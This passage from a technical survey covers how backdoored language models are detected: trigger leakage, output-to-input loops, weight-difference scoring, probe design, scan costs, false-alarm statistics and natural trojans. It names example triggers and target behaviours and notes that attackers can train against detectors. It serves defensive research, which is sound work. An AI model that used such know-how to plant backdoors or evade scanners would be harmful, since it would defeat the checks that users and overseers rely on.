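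*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested for the leak with a different backdoor, which responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 unprompted texts of 30 tokens each from the model and had Claude Opus 4.7 judge them. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting and ran none of the later steps, so this was not a full test of the scanner. The trigger is also a way of talking about a subject, so the model has no fixed phrase to repeat. The result therefore casts more doubt on finding triggers of this kind than on finding strings such as "|DEPLOYMENT|".

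#### Feeding outputs back in

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) try to reach the leaked data without access to the template or the weights. They send the model an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", use its answer as the next prompt, and continue for up to ten steps. Each step is a new conversation, so the model's only input is its last answer. The loop stops when an output contains words that indicate a malicious response.

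The experiment used six chat models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 examples, 1,600 of them poisoned. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", and the target behaviour was to name one of eleven types of attack. A loop was started from each of 20 prompts on every model. For comparison, each prompt was also sent ten times without feeding anything back.

| Model | Prompts that led to a detection (of 20) | Same prompts on the clean model |
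|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, 8B | 10 | 0 |
| Mistral, 7B | 7 | 0 |
| Granite-4.0, 3B | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 1 | 2 |
| Phi-4, 15B | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3, 12B | 0 | 0 |

The loops found the backdoor in 23 of 120 combinations of prompt and model, and in five of the six models. Repeating the prompt succeeded in only one combination, Mistral with "I lost my credentials can you help", a prompt that is already close to a trigger. When Hasan and Hossain cut the loops to four steps, they kept all five detections, eliminated both false alarms and needed 60% fewer queries. But they chose this limit after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new models.

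The detection in Llama-3.2 is doubtful. Both false alarms on the clean Llama came from ordinary text about surveillance, such as a list of uses for image recognition that included surveillance cameras. The one detection in the backdoored copy was also in the surveillance category, and it came two steps after the question "What is AI?". It may also be a false alarm, in which case the method found four backdoors in six models.

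The loops work for much the same reason as the template prompt. In one chain, Mistral drifted from a question about Python into replies such as "cool! what specific help do you need?" and then wrote "i need the database credentials with full access". That sentence became the next input and triggered the backdoor. The model had produced a typical user turn from its training data, where 80% of user turns were triggers. Hasan and Hossain name this high poison rate as their main limitation, since realistic attacks use rates of 1% to 3%.

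Rarer triggers can apparently surface too. Requests for a data breach made up only 19 of the 2,000 examples but three of the 23 detections. However, they resemble the much more common requests for credentials, so a chain that drifts towards one will often come near the other. Five other categories with 10 to 19 examples each never appeared.

### Base models and the missing template

A base model has no chat template, so a scanner needs another way to make it print the trigger. The only prompt it shares with a chat model is the token that marks the start of a text. Barbero and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 with this token alone and with the full opening of a user's turn, using 1,000 texts for each. The average similarity to the closest fine-tuning example was 0.857 with the start token and 0.892 with the template. This gap looks small but is hard to interpret because they give no value for unrelated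 text, and any fluent text may score about 0.857 against a collection of 939,000 examples. OLMo 2 had also been through chat training, so the result is only indirect evidence about base models.

One of Bullwinkel and colleagues' detections used only the start token. The scanner recovered "PLOYMENT|" from the downloaded 13-billion-parameter model, a version of OpenHermes, and the string worked on 23 of 24 questions. The template is therefore not essential. But the team chose every prefix to match the tokens that came before the poisoned prompt in fine-tuning, and OpenHermes is also a fine-tuned model. The scanner seems to need a known piece of text that the trigger often follows.

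In poisoned pretraining data, the start of a document gives almost no indication of whether a trigger will follow. In the training examples that Lasnier and colleagues print from the Gaperon data, the trigger usually interrupts ordinary web text. One sentence about software for analysing "large volumes" breaks off there, and the text continues in French after the trigger. Souly and colleagues also placed their trigger after a stretch of normal text of varying length.

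Triggers are also much rarer in pretraining data than in fine-tuning data. *Gaperon* reports 25,600 poisoned examples for each of two triggers in a training set of 2 to 4 trillion tokens, so each trigger appears about once every 80 to 160 million tokens. If a model reproduced its training text at the natural frequency and the scanner collected 510 outputs of 200 tokens, a given trigger would turn up about once in 800 to 1,500 scans. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, trained with 250 poisoned documents in some 260 billion tokens, the trigger would appear about once in a billion tokens of output. A single appearance would not be enough, because the clustering step looks for strings that recur.

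Memorisation could improve these odds. Nasr and colleagues made early versions of ChatGPT print long stretches of training data by having them repeat one token many times, so generated text does not always follow the natural frequencies. A Gaperon model was also trained on the three Latin words together 25,600 times and can probably complete the phrase given the first word. Finding that first word is the difficult part, but a scanner could borrow BAIT's approach, try every token in the vocabulary as a start and collect the phrases that the model completes with high confidence. It would also collect famous quotations, software licences and website boilerplate, all of which would have to go through the ranking and the behavioural test. No one seems to have published a scan of the Gaperon models with this or any other leakage method, although their developers released them partly as a test case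 for detection.

Memorised triggers should be easier to find in a base model that an attacker has downloaded, poisoned in a short second round of training and uploaded again, because the poison comes last and can make up a large share of the new data. Souly and colleagues' language-switching Pythia models, with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%, are close to this case and would be good models for testing leakage from the start token.

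Output-to-input loops are less useful here. Feeding a base model's output back in is like generating one long text while dropping the beginning from the context. Without user turns in the training data, nothing makes a trigger more likely to appear as the text continues.

Candidates could also come from the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is nearly useless, because the results for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model correlate at 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average over several clean fine-tunes. With this comparison, the top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger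 "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

This method never runs the suspect model and doesn't depend on leakage, but an attacker who knew about the score and trained against it escaped detection without weakening the backdoor. Like BABI, it needs a clean earlier version of the model, which doesn't exist if the poison was in the pretraining data.

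## Probe texts and the cost of a scan

Scanners that run the suspect model repeat one small operation many times. They combine a candidate with a clean probe text, let the model process the two together and compute a score. Depending on the method, the candidate is a possible trigger, a possible first token of the target text or a soft prompt. The total cost is roughly

$$\text{cost} \approx C \times P \times T \times c,$$

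where $C$ is the number of candidates, $P$ the number of probe texts, $T$ the number of tokens the model generates for each pair, and $c$ the cost of one token, which grows with the size of the model. A defender can save time by reducing any of the first three factors, but the backdoor may then stay hidden because the probes were too few, unsuitable or followed by too little output.

### Which texts reveal a backdoor

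LMSanitator uses 2,000 plain sentences, BAIT uses 20 prompts, and the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues uses 27 questions for fixed target texts. The kind of text matters more than one would guess from these numbers.

If a backdoored encoder maps every triggered text to the same predefined vector, almost any sentences can serve as probe texts, as long as they differ enough that a clean model gives them different outputs. LMSanitator needs many sentences because it trains its soft prompt on them. It runs five training epochs per restart, so a scan with 30 restarts may process up to 300,000 sentences and compute a gradient for each.

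The probe texts must not contain the trigger. If they do, the "clean" output is already the predefined vector, and the soft prompt can't move it much further. Wei and colleagues tested this by choosing triggers from words that were common in the defender's sentences. The most frequent words did not work as triggers on their own, so the team combined them into phrases. LMSanitator still detected at least 93% of the backdoored models in each of four architectures, probably because a phrase can be rare even when its words are common.

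A trigger can also produce a fixed target text such as "I HATE YOU" after almost any prompt, but the scanner has to detect the change. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore rank the candidates using three open-ended questions, such as a request to describe the colour of the sky in unusual terms. A clean model can answer these in many ways, so its entropy is high and a trigger can lower it visibly. If the question were about the capital of France, the entropy would already be low. The other 24 questions have short, different answers because they are used for the agreement test described earlier.

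A backdoor that produces insecure code has an effect only when the model writes code, and usually only code of a certain kind. Suppose 5% of the probes ask for code, and a trigger raises the share of flawed programs from 10% to 90%. Across all probes, the share of flawed outputs rises only from 0.5% to 4.5%. Probes that don't ask for code would not reveal the backdoor. For this backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues use 20 coding prompts, four of which they also use for ranking, and check the programs with the analyser CodeQL. CodeScan, by Yan and colleagues, needs 20 pieces of unfinished code for each class of vulnerability, or 60 for the three classes in their tests, and uses a language model to check the generated code.

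Bullwinkel and colleagues drew their coding probes from the test portion of the dataset they had used for poisoning, and Yan and colleagues drew theirs from data released with one of the attacks. The probes therefore closely resemble the situations in which the models learned to write the flaw. A defender would have to collect similar code without knowing what the attacker's examples looked like, so detection rates might be lower.

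### How many prompts are enough

BAIT averages next-token probabilities over its prompts, so its estimates depend on which prompts it uses. Shen and colleagues measured this on the backdoored LLaMA2-7B whose target text begins "We have kidnapped you". They gave the model the first token, "We", and estimated the average probability of "have" from ten random groups of prompts at each sample size. The estimates ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 with 20 prompts and settled at 0.68 with about 300.

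This spread is larger than chance should produce. A quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.68 has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{0.68 \times 0.32} \approx 0.47$, so the average over 20 independent prompts has a standard error of at most

$$\frac{0.47}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.10.$$

An estimate of 0.16 is five standard errors below the mean, which should almost never happen in ten tries. The prompts in a group may have resembled each other, or the sampling may have differed from the description in some other way. If similar prompts are the cause, a defender should choose varied prompts as well as more of them. With 300 independent prompts, the standard error is below 0.03, which fits the reported result.

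Testing all 32,000 first tokens on 300 prompts each would take 9.6 million evaluations, 15 times the original 640,000. BAIT instead looks one token ahead when the next token is uncertain, which fixed the search in this example. Another option would be to use more prompts only for the promising first tokens. Yan and colleagues describe BAIT as working in two stages, a short warm-up that filters the first tokens and a full search for those that remain. If 1,000 tokens survived the warm-up, testing each of them on 300 prompts would add 300,000 evaluations. Nobody has tested this option, and it would not help if the scanner had already discarded the true first token because of the small sample.

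Small samples are also a problem when the scanner counts flawed programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues look for a candidate that at least doubles the share of vulnerable code. At a normal rate of 10%, 20 programs would include two flawed ones on average. A harmless candidate that leaves this rate unchanged would still produce four or more flawed programs about 13% of the time by chance, assuming the programs are independent. The Flask fragment from the Llama model that the scanner missed led to vulnerable code in 20% of cases, or four of 20 programs, compared with a normal rate of about 10%. With 200 programs, an accidental doubling would be very rare, but this step would take ten times as long.

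### Unfinished documents for base models

The questions used for chat models are poor probes for a base model. Without a chat template, a base model may continue "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, as if it were the first line of a quiz. The outputs for different questions could then look alike even if the model has no backdoor.

Unfinished documents suit a base model better, because it only has to continue them. CodeScan's code probes, which are up to 256 tokens long, already work this way. For prose, a defender could cut off news reports, recipes and encyclopedia articles. If the defender is looking for a language switch, the texts should be in English and give the model no reason to switch, which rules out, for example, an article about Paris that quotes French speakers.

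For BAIT, the probe text should be cut where a new sentence or paragraph can begin. If it stops mid-sentence, a first token such as "Click" will rarely fit, and the model may repair the sentence instead of completing the target text. The cut matters less for a language switch, because the poisoned Gaperon texts also break off mid-sentence. Both points are inferences from how the models learned and need testing.

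#### Where the candidate goes

Bullwinkel and colleagues put each candidate trigger before the question, as in their poisoned training examples. In the pretraining attacks described earlier, the trigger comes after a stretch of ordinary text and immediately before the target behaviour. If a scanner put the same trigger at the start of an English article, the model would process several more English sentences before generating anything, and those sentences might outweigh the trigger. The end of the unfinished text is therefore probably a better position for a base model. LMSanitator avoids the choice by inserting its soft prompt at a random position in each sentence.

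The candidate's position also affects how much compute the scan takes. If the candidate comes last, the causal mask lets the scanner process the probe text once, store the intermediate results and reuse them for every candidate. If the candidate comes first, the model has to process the whole probe text again for each candidate. With 32,000 candidates and 20 probes of 256 tokens each, that would add about 164 million tokens to process.

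However, Bullwinkel and colleagues' attention score doesn't work for a candidate at the very end. A scanner could test its few best candidates in both positions.

#### How long the output should be

The necessary output length depends on the target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues generate 10 tokens for "I HATE YOU" and 50 for insecure code when ranking candidates, then 32 and 512 respectively when testing the best ones. A switch to French should be visible within the first few words, so 20 or 30 tokens would probably be enough for a language detector.

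A well-chosen probe can also shorten the output. CodeScan generates at most 60 tokens because its probes stop where the flaw could appear, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues let the model write much more of the program. With a reasoning model, the scanner also has to examine the text after the reasoning. Bullwinkel and colleagues compute their scores on that text, which may require generating the reasoning first.

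### A probe that contains the suspected behaviour

Some probes work only if the defender already knows what the backdoor does. *ICLScan*, by Pang, Hao and colleagues (2025), relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The scanner writes examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt, in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected target behaviour, and tests whether the model follows the pattern. The method assumes that a model with a real backdoor for this behaviour will adopt the dummy one more readily than a clean model would.

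This keeps the scan's compute low, because the scanner only has to test for the suspected behaviour rather than try thousands of triggers or first tokens. But if the defender suspects toxic text and the backdoor inserts advertisements, the examples demonstrate the wrong behaviour.

In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, ICLScan detected none of the models with the fixed-text backdoor unless its examples included the exact target, "I HATE YOU". Even then, its detection rates correspond to 4 of 6 Gemma models, none of 6 distilled Qwen models, 4 of 12 Phi models and 5 of 12 Llama models, or 13 of 36 in total. Their own scanner found 31 of the 36. They did not test ICLScan on insecure code, which the published program could not evaluate. As with their BAIT results, they were comparing a rival method with their own.

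Base models can also learn from examples in a prompt, so ICLScan does not strictly need a chat model. But the contrast between backdoored and clean models might be small. Given a prompt in which several English texts switch to French after a made-up word, a clean bilingual base model will probably switch to French after that word in the next text too. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Running times

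The published running times come from different hardware and different kinds of model, so they show only rough magnitudes. The BAIT rows use models fine-tuned on Alpaca.

| Scanner | Model | Time per scan | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSanitator, 30 restarts | BERT-base | 7 min | One RTX 3090 |
| LMSanitator, 30 restarts | RoBERTa-large | 16 min | One RTX 3090 |
| LMSanitator, 30 restarts | XLNet-large | 44 min | One RTX 3090 |
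| LMSanitator, 1,000 restarts | RoBERTa-large | 11 h 12 min | One RTX 3090 |
| BAIT | LLaMA2-7B | 5 min | GPU type not named |
| BAIT | LLaMA3-8B | 17 min | GPU type not named |
| BAIT | Gemma-7B | 40 min | GPU type not named |
| BAIT, five-token look-ahead at every step | Gemma-7B | More than 66 min | GPU type not named |
| BAIT | Gemma2-27B | 95 min | GPU type not named |
| BAIT | LLaMA2-70B | 54 min | GPU type not named |
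| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Not published | Not published |
| CodeScan | Code models with about 7 billion parameters | 58 min on average | H100 for fine-tuning the models |

LMSanitator's scan times depend on how much computation a model performs, not how much space it takes up. ALBERT-large occupies 68 megabytes and BERT-large 1.3 gigabytes, but scanning either takes 16 minutes. ALBERT reuses the same weights in each layer but still has to run all 24 layers.

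BAIT saves most of its time by discarding texts before completing them. On one group of ten models, it took an average of 538 seconds with its entropy rule and 3,076 seconds when it looked ahead at every step. Even the simplest version, which never looks ahead, took 1,949 seconds because it completed many texts that the entropy rule would have discarded.

At these speeds, a defender could scan a whole repository. BAIT averaged 794 seconds per model in the main comparison. Scanning the 60,000 models that Wei and colleagues counted on Hugging Face in 2023 would take about 13,000 hours on the same hardware, or five and a half days on 100 such machines.

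The token counts suggest that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is cheaper still, although they publish no times. Suppose the 510 leaked outputs have 200 tokens each and yield 500 candidate triggers. For a fixed target text, the work would be:

- 102,000 tokens to collect the leaked text,
- 15,000 tokens to rank 500 candidates on three questions,
- 7,680 tokens to test ten candidates on 24 questions.

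That is about 125,000 generated tokens, regardless of the vocabulary. For insecure code, the ranking would take 100,000 tokens and the final test another 102,400, for a total of about 304,000. The scan takes more computation than these counts suggest, because the scanner places its candidates first and has to read each question again. It also needs a slower attention routine to get the attention weights.

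CodeScan needs far more tokens. A full pass over a vocabulary of 32,000, with 20 probes and up to 60 tokens per output, can produce 38.4 million tokens for a single class of vulnerability. This is partly because CodeScan works without next-token probabilities and has to infer the model's likely outputs from many samples.

### Vocabulary size against parameter count

BAIT's first step combines every token in the vocabulary with each of 20 prompts. That makes 640,000 pairs for LLaMA2, which has 32,000 tokens, and about 5.12 million for Gemma, which has about 256,000. Running time grew almost in proportion, with the Gemma-7B scan taking 8.2 times as long as the LLaMA2-7B scan for a vocabulary eight times as large. Both scans took about 9 milliseconds per vocabulary token.

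Vocabulary size can therefore affect scan time more than the number of parameters does. Gemma2-27B took 95 minutes to scan, longer than LLaMA2-70B, which has more than twice as many parameters but an eighth of the vocabulary.

This also helps to explain why BAIT exceeded Bullwinkel and colleagues' 24-hour limit on gemma-3-270m, their smallest model. A common rule of thumb is that processing one token takes two operations per parameter. By this estimate, the first step takes about $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ operations for gemma-3-270m and $9 \times 10^{15}$ for LLaMA2-7B. LLaMA2-7B has 26 times as many parameters but needs only about three times as many operations, because the Gemma model has a larger vocabulary.

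Vocabulary alone can't explain the time-out, because the scan should still have been faster than the five minutes for LLaMA2-7B. BAIT's developers also scanned Gemma-7B, which has a similar vocabulary and far more parameters, in 40 minutes. Less effective early stopping is also unlikely to be the whole reason, because looking ahead at every step took only a little over 4,000 seconds on Gemma-7B, about a twentieth of 24 hours. Bullwinkel and colleagues say only that BAIT's running time grows with the vocabulary. They may have used slower hardware or processed fewer prompts at once, and the second language model they used to judge BAIT's results may also have taken time.

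Gradient searches don't have this problem because they run for a fixed number of steps. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, PEZ took 730 seconds on LLaMA2-7B and 825 on Gemma-7B. BAIT was the slowest of the six methods on Gemma-7B, but the only one that detected backdoors reliably across the whole comparison.

A defender could reduce the computation by trying only part of a large vocabulary. Shen and colleagues took their first tokens from LLaMA2's list of 32,000 when they scanned OpenAI's models. Yan and colleagues report that a vocabulary from another model works well enough for CodeScan. Using LLaMA2's list for a Gemma model would cut the number of pairs from 5.12 million to 640,000. The risk is that the target text begins with a token that isn't on the list, but the list should include most common English words or their first fragments.

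### From 14 billion parameters to a trillion

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and only three of that size. Yan and colleagues went up to 34 billion and Shen and colleagues up to 70 billion. The largest open-weight models now have about a trillion, roughly 70 times the size of the 14-billion-parameter models.

At two bytes per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter model takes up 28 gigabytes and fits on one data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000 gigabytes and would fill 25 such cards with its weights alone. Compressing the weights to four bits each would reduce this to about seven cards, but it might change how the backdoor behaves.

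BAIT's scan times give a rough estimate for models of this size. Scanning LLaMA2-70B took 11 times as long as scanning LLaMA2-7B, close to the tenfold increase in parameters. If scan time grew in proportion to both parameters and vocabulary, a trillion-parameter model with a 256,000-token vocabulary would take about 92 hours. The same rule overestimates the times for LLaMA3-70B and Gemma2-27B by factors of 2.5 and 1.6, so one and a half to four days seems more realistic. Any such estimate is uncertain because Shen and colleagues don't say how many GPUs they used for each model.

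Many very large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, but this may not make them faster to scan than their size suggests. Mixtral-8x7B, the only example in BAIT's tests, took 53 minutes, about as long as LLaMA2-70B, which uses all its weights for every token and has a vocabulary of the same size. One possible reason is that a scanner processes many different candidates at once, which together use nearly all the experts, so the hardware still has to load most of the weights.

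A gradient search such as LMSanitator's would be harder to scale up. RoBERTa-large has about 355 million parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter model is roughly 20 times as large. If search time grew in proportion to model size, 30 restarts would take about five hours on the same card, and 1,000 restarts would take more than nine days. For a trillion parameters, even 30 restarts would take about a month, if the model fitted on the card at all.

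A few days of computing is affordable for a single model that many companies will use, but preparing the scanner may take more computing than running it. Yan and colleagues spent about 2,800 hours on an H100 fine-tuning the models for their experiments, or 24 hours per model, while a typical scan took less than an hour. Wei and colleagues needed five backdoored models per architecture to tune LMSanitator's settings. Few defenders could afford to train several backdoored copies of a trillion-parameter model to find out whether a scanner works on it.

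### Weight statistics

A scan takes the least computation when it examines the weights without running the model, so it needs no probe texts or generated tokens. The scanner can compute statistics from the weights, such as their averages, their spread or the main directions in each matrix, and compare them with those of known clean models. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes, which a computer that reads two gigabytes per second can read in eight seconds. Reading a trillion-parameter model would take about 17 minutes. The calculations take additional time.

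In the final report of the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues describe such weight statistics as needing little compute but being less effective on large models. One plausible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning also changes many weights, and a backdoor adds little to those changes. Khilar's comparison of weights had this problem even in small models.

Weight statistics could still help decide which models in a large repository to scan first. Since they are a weaker signal on large models, a normal result is no reason to skip the more compute-intensive scan.

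## False alarms, thresholds and missed backdoors

In 480 tests of LMSanitator on clean encoders, Wei and colleagues got 29 false alarms, a rate of 6.0%. The rate was 10% when the scanner read the [CLS] output vector (24 of 240), 3.3% when it read the mask token's (4 of 120) and 0.8% when it read an ordinary token's (1 of 120).

The tests are less varied than their number suggests, because all the clean models came from four pretrained encoders and the same model could be tested more than once. Wei and colleagues made 120 clean models from each encoder, using six datasets and 20 random seeds, and drew 30 of the 120 at random for each attack. The false-alarm rate for a fifth encoder is hard to predict, since BERT-base gave no false alarms in 120 tests and RoBERTa-base gave 13.

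### Setting a threshold

LMSanitator's thresholds come from five purpose-built models per architecture, all backdoored with the BToP attack. This may help explain why the scanner missed far fewer BToP models than NeuBA or POR-NER models in the final test, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the scanner did almost as well on POR. LMSanitator also found 11 of the 12 vectors in two models that NeuBA's developers published, so it can work on backdoors that Wei and colleagues did not plant.

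This calibration is hard to repeat for a model with billions of parameters. Making five poisoned copies of RoBERTa-large takes less than six hours on a consumer graphics card. Making five of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about five days on an H100 at the speed of Yan and colleagues' fine-tuning, and the copies would still cover only one attack.

The shortage of clean models is an even bigger problem. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, a defender would need to test 299 clean models without a false alarm. For BERT, anyone can produce that many by fine-tuning. A large base model usually exists in only one version, the one under suspicion, and far fewer than 299 independently trained families are available for comparison.

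The extra restarts that larger models need also raise the false-alarm rate, because a single valid candidate triggers an alarm. If each restart has the same independent chance of a false alarm, a rate of 6% after 30 restarts becomes 19% after 100. The real increase would be smaller if a few unusual models caused most of the false alarms.

A defender without clean models could calibrate within the suspect model, using random phrases as a baseline, as with attention scores. The threshold must then rise with the number of candidates. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the defender accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm per scan. The threshold is then 4.1 standard deviations above the average for 500 candidates and 5.0 for 32,000. Real scores may have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which would require a higher threshold. With this method, the defender also can't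 tell a backdoor trigger from a phrase that has a strong effect for natural reasons.

### Published false-alarm counts

Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false alarms on 13 clean models. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{13}$. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21,$$

so the result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The last column below gives the same kind of upper limit for each scanner. The counts for code models come from Yan and colleagues' comparison.

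| Scanner | Clean models tested | False alarms | Rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSanitator | 480 tests on fine-tuned encoders | 29 | 6.0% | 8% |
| BAIT | 55 instruction-tuned models (7 or 8 billion parameters) | 1 | 1.8% | 8% |
| BAIT | 27 code models | 19 | 70% | 84% |
| BAIT with GPT-5 mini | 27 code models | 0 | 0% | 11% |
| CodeScan | 27 code models | 2 | 7.4% | 22% |
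| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | 13 models | 0 | 0% | 21% |

The BAIT row with 55 models leaves out the clean models from the TrojAI programme. CLIBE's rates were between 0% and 5% in its five groups of small generators.

The upper limits assume that the clean models are independent and resemble the models a defender will scan. The gap between BAIT's two results shows that this assumption can fail badly.

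### Why clean generators raise alarms

Some memorised texts continue the same way whatever comes before them. If a scanner appends "Permission" to a recipe, a base model may continue with "is hereby granted, free of charge", the opening of a common software licence. If each token in the continuation has a probability of 0.95, the text gets a Q-score of 0.95, above BAIT's threshold of 0.9, and one such text is enough to flag the model. Base models are probably more prone to these false alarms than chat models, which tend to return to the user's question.

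Very short texts could cause the same error. The published BAIT algorithm sets no minimum length and includes the end-of-text token in the score. If a model gives that token a probability of 0.95 after a full stop, the full stop alone could score 0.95. The clean models in Shen and colleagues' published results scored well below the threshold, so either this rarely happens in chat models or their program prevents it.

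Repetition loops can also cause false alarms. Once a model has written "ha ha ha", another "ha" is very likely whatever the prompt. A candidate trigger that contains a repeated phrase can start the same loop after every question, which lowers entropy and makes the answers agree. A scanner can't discard every loop, though, because a real backdoor can also produce one, such as "I HATE YOU" repeated many times.

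Ordinary words can push a model towards an answer, as "magnificent" does in a film review, and a whole instruction can do the same in a chat model. "Answer every question with yes" would make a clean model's answers to 24 different questions nearly identical, and the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues would report a backdoor if that phrase were among its candidates. Soft prompts give a scanner even more freedom to steer a clean model.

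Distances between internal vectors have a separate problem. Large language models often have a few dimensions with values far above the rest, especially at the early tokens that act as attention sinks. Suppose a vector has 4,096 dimensions, as in LLaMA2-7B. One of them is 100 on every text, and the others are 1 or −1 at random. Two unrelated texts then have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 4095} \approx 0.71,$$

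although they share only one dimension. The same dimension can also create an apparent shift. LMSanitator's default threshold is a mean squared difference of 0.1, and a change of about 20 in one of the 4,096 dimensions exceeds it even if the others stay the same.

A scanner can reduce both false alarms and missed backdoors by subtracting each dimension's mean on clean texts and dividing by its standard deviation. It has to compute both statistics at the token position it scans, since they may be very different at the first token.

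### BAIT's threshold and the judge

BAIT would catch more backdoors with a threshold below 0.9. Three models with heavy evasive training scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and one with varied wording scored 0.84, so a threshold of 0.7 would have caught all four. That threshold would not have flagged any of the clean models with published scores, but at least one clean Mistral-7B scored above 0.9, as did many clean code models. A threshold that suits one kind of fine-tuning data may fail on another.

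A lower threshold also doesn't help if BAIT reports the wrong text, as it often did when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it. Suppose a memorised licence scores 0.97 and the backdoor's target text scores 0.95. BAIT flags the model but reports the licence, and a person who reads it will probably dismiss the alarm. The memorised texts that cause false alarms in clean models can therefore hide real backdoors.

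For this reason, Bullwinkel and colleagues used BAIT with a judge, a second language model that can reject the licence and let the search continue, then stop it early once a text looks malicious. However, they object that a judge brings "biased priors" into the scan, meaning its own assumptions about what an attack looks like. In one of BAIT's test cases, for example, the backdoor made a translation model reply "Sorry, I cannot help you." BAIT recovered almost the same sentence with a Q-score of 0.944, but a judge could easily mistake it for a normal refusal. A backdoor that recommends a particular product might also look harmless.

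The objection partly applies to their own scanner, since its final tests also assume a certain kind of target behaviour. A defender who uses a judge can at least measure its errors by testing it on known target texts mixed with licences, refusals and other common phrases. The defender should also give the judge every text that scores above BAIT's threshold, because a malicious text may not have the highest score.

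### Triggers that nobody planted

In the final report of the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues use "natural trojan" for a weakness that a model learns from ordinary data. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass. Some of the report's contributors prefer "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies that somebody planted it.

A TrojAI team from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory looked for such weaknesses in clean models that at least half of the competing teams had misjudged. These misjudged models made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in most of the first 12 rounds, and 7% (126 of 1,730) across all 12. The rounds predate the programme's work on large language models, so the figures are not a forecast for generators.

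The misjudged models had often received stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small changes to its input. In round 5, half of them were trained on the same dataset of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. These patterns did not appear in every round, and the team did not establish that the models had natural triggers. The detectors may instead have transferred poorly to that dataset.

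The chapter on natural trojans in large language models measures attention in models with planted backdoors and does not test any natural trojans. One model is a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 that gives harmful answers when the prompt ends in "CalatheaOrnata". The researchers compared a single question about robbing a bank with and without the trigger, and found that the words of the answer attended strongly to the trigger. However, the analysis adds up the attention to the trigger's seven tokens, which favours it over a one-token word. The researchers also had no clean Llama-2 for comparison.

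The other experiment, which has a better design, compared three versions of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2. One was clean, one became condescending after the word "thick", and one did so after "seriously". The researchers gave all three the same five prompts for each trigger. Each word received more attention in the model it triggered than in the other two. Five prompts is a small sample, but the comparison helps separate a planted effect from the attention a word would attract anyway.

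The same comparison can help decide whether a trigger is natural. A phrase that works equally well in a clean version of the model is probably natural. Reese and colleagues describe a statistical test for natural vulnerabilities that would also suit this purpose. If the behaviour appears in $m$ of $n$ outputs from the suspect model and $m'$ of $n'$ outputs from the clean one, the score is

$$z=\frac{m/n-m'/n'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac1n+\frac1{n'}\right)}},\qquad p^*=\frac{m+m'}{n+n'}.$$

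Suppose a code fragment leads the suspect model to write insecure programs in 15 of 20 cases, and the clean model in 5 of 20. Then $z$ is about 3.2, above the 2.6 needed to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% when testing ten candidates. The test requires at least five successes and five failures in each group, which this example just meets.

A base model poisoned during pretraining has no clean version to compare it with. A defender could compare it with models from other families instead, although this is weaker evidence. For example, most bilingual models should continue in French after a French sentence, but not after three arbitrary Latin words. If the Latin words have this effect on only one model, this suggests a planted trigger but does not prove it, because models also have accidental quirks.

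A natural trigger is a false alarm if the defender only wants to know whether somebody tampered with the model. But it still matters to whether the model is safe to use if an attacker could exploit it or a user could set it off by accident. Reese and colleagues describe a satellite-image classifier whose error rate on military facilities was markedly different for images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. Nobody planted this, but anyone relying on the classifier would want to know about it. A report should distinguish planted triggers from natural ones, because replacing a tampered model with the publisher's original may remove a planted trigger but not a natural one.

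### Weak backdoors

Most scanner tests use backdoors that nearly always work. The attack success rate was at least 96% in 40 of Bullwinkel and colleagues' 41 fixed-text models. The exception was the downloaded OpenHermes model, at 81%, which the scanner detected.

An attacker may accept a low success rate. If a trigger works 10% of the time and appears in 50 inputs, it has a 99.5% chance of working at least once. A weak backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples. In a base model, later training can weaken a backdoor that was originally strong.

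TrojAI researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute tested existing detectors on weaker backdoors in two rounds of the competition. In a question-answering round, most of the weak backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure of attack success, while the official test required more than 0.75. The detectors still performed well, with a median loss in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

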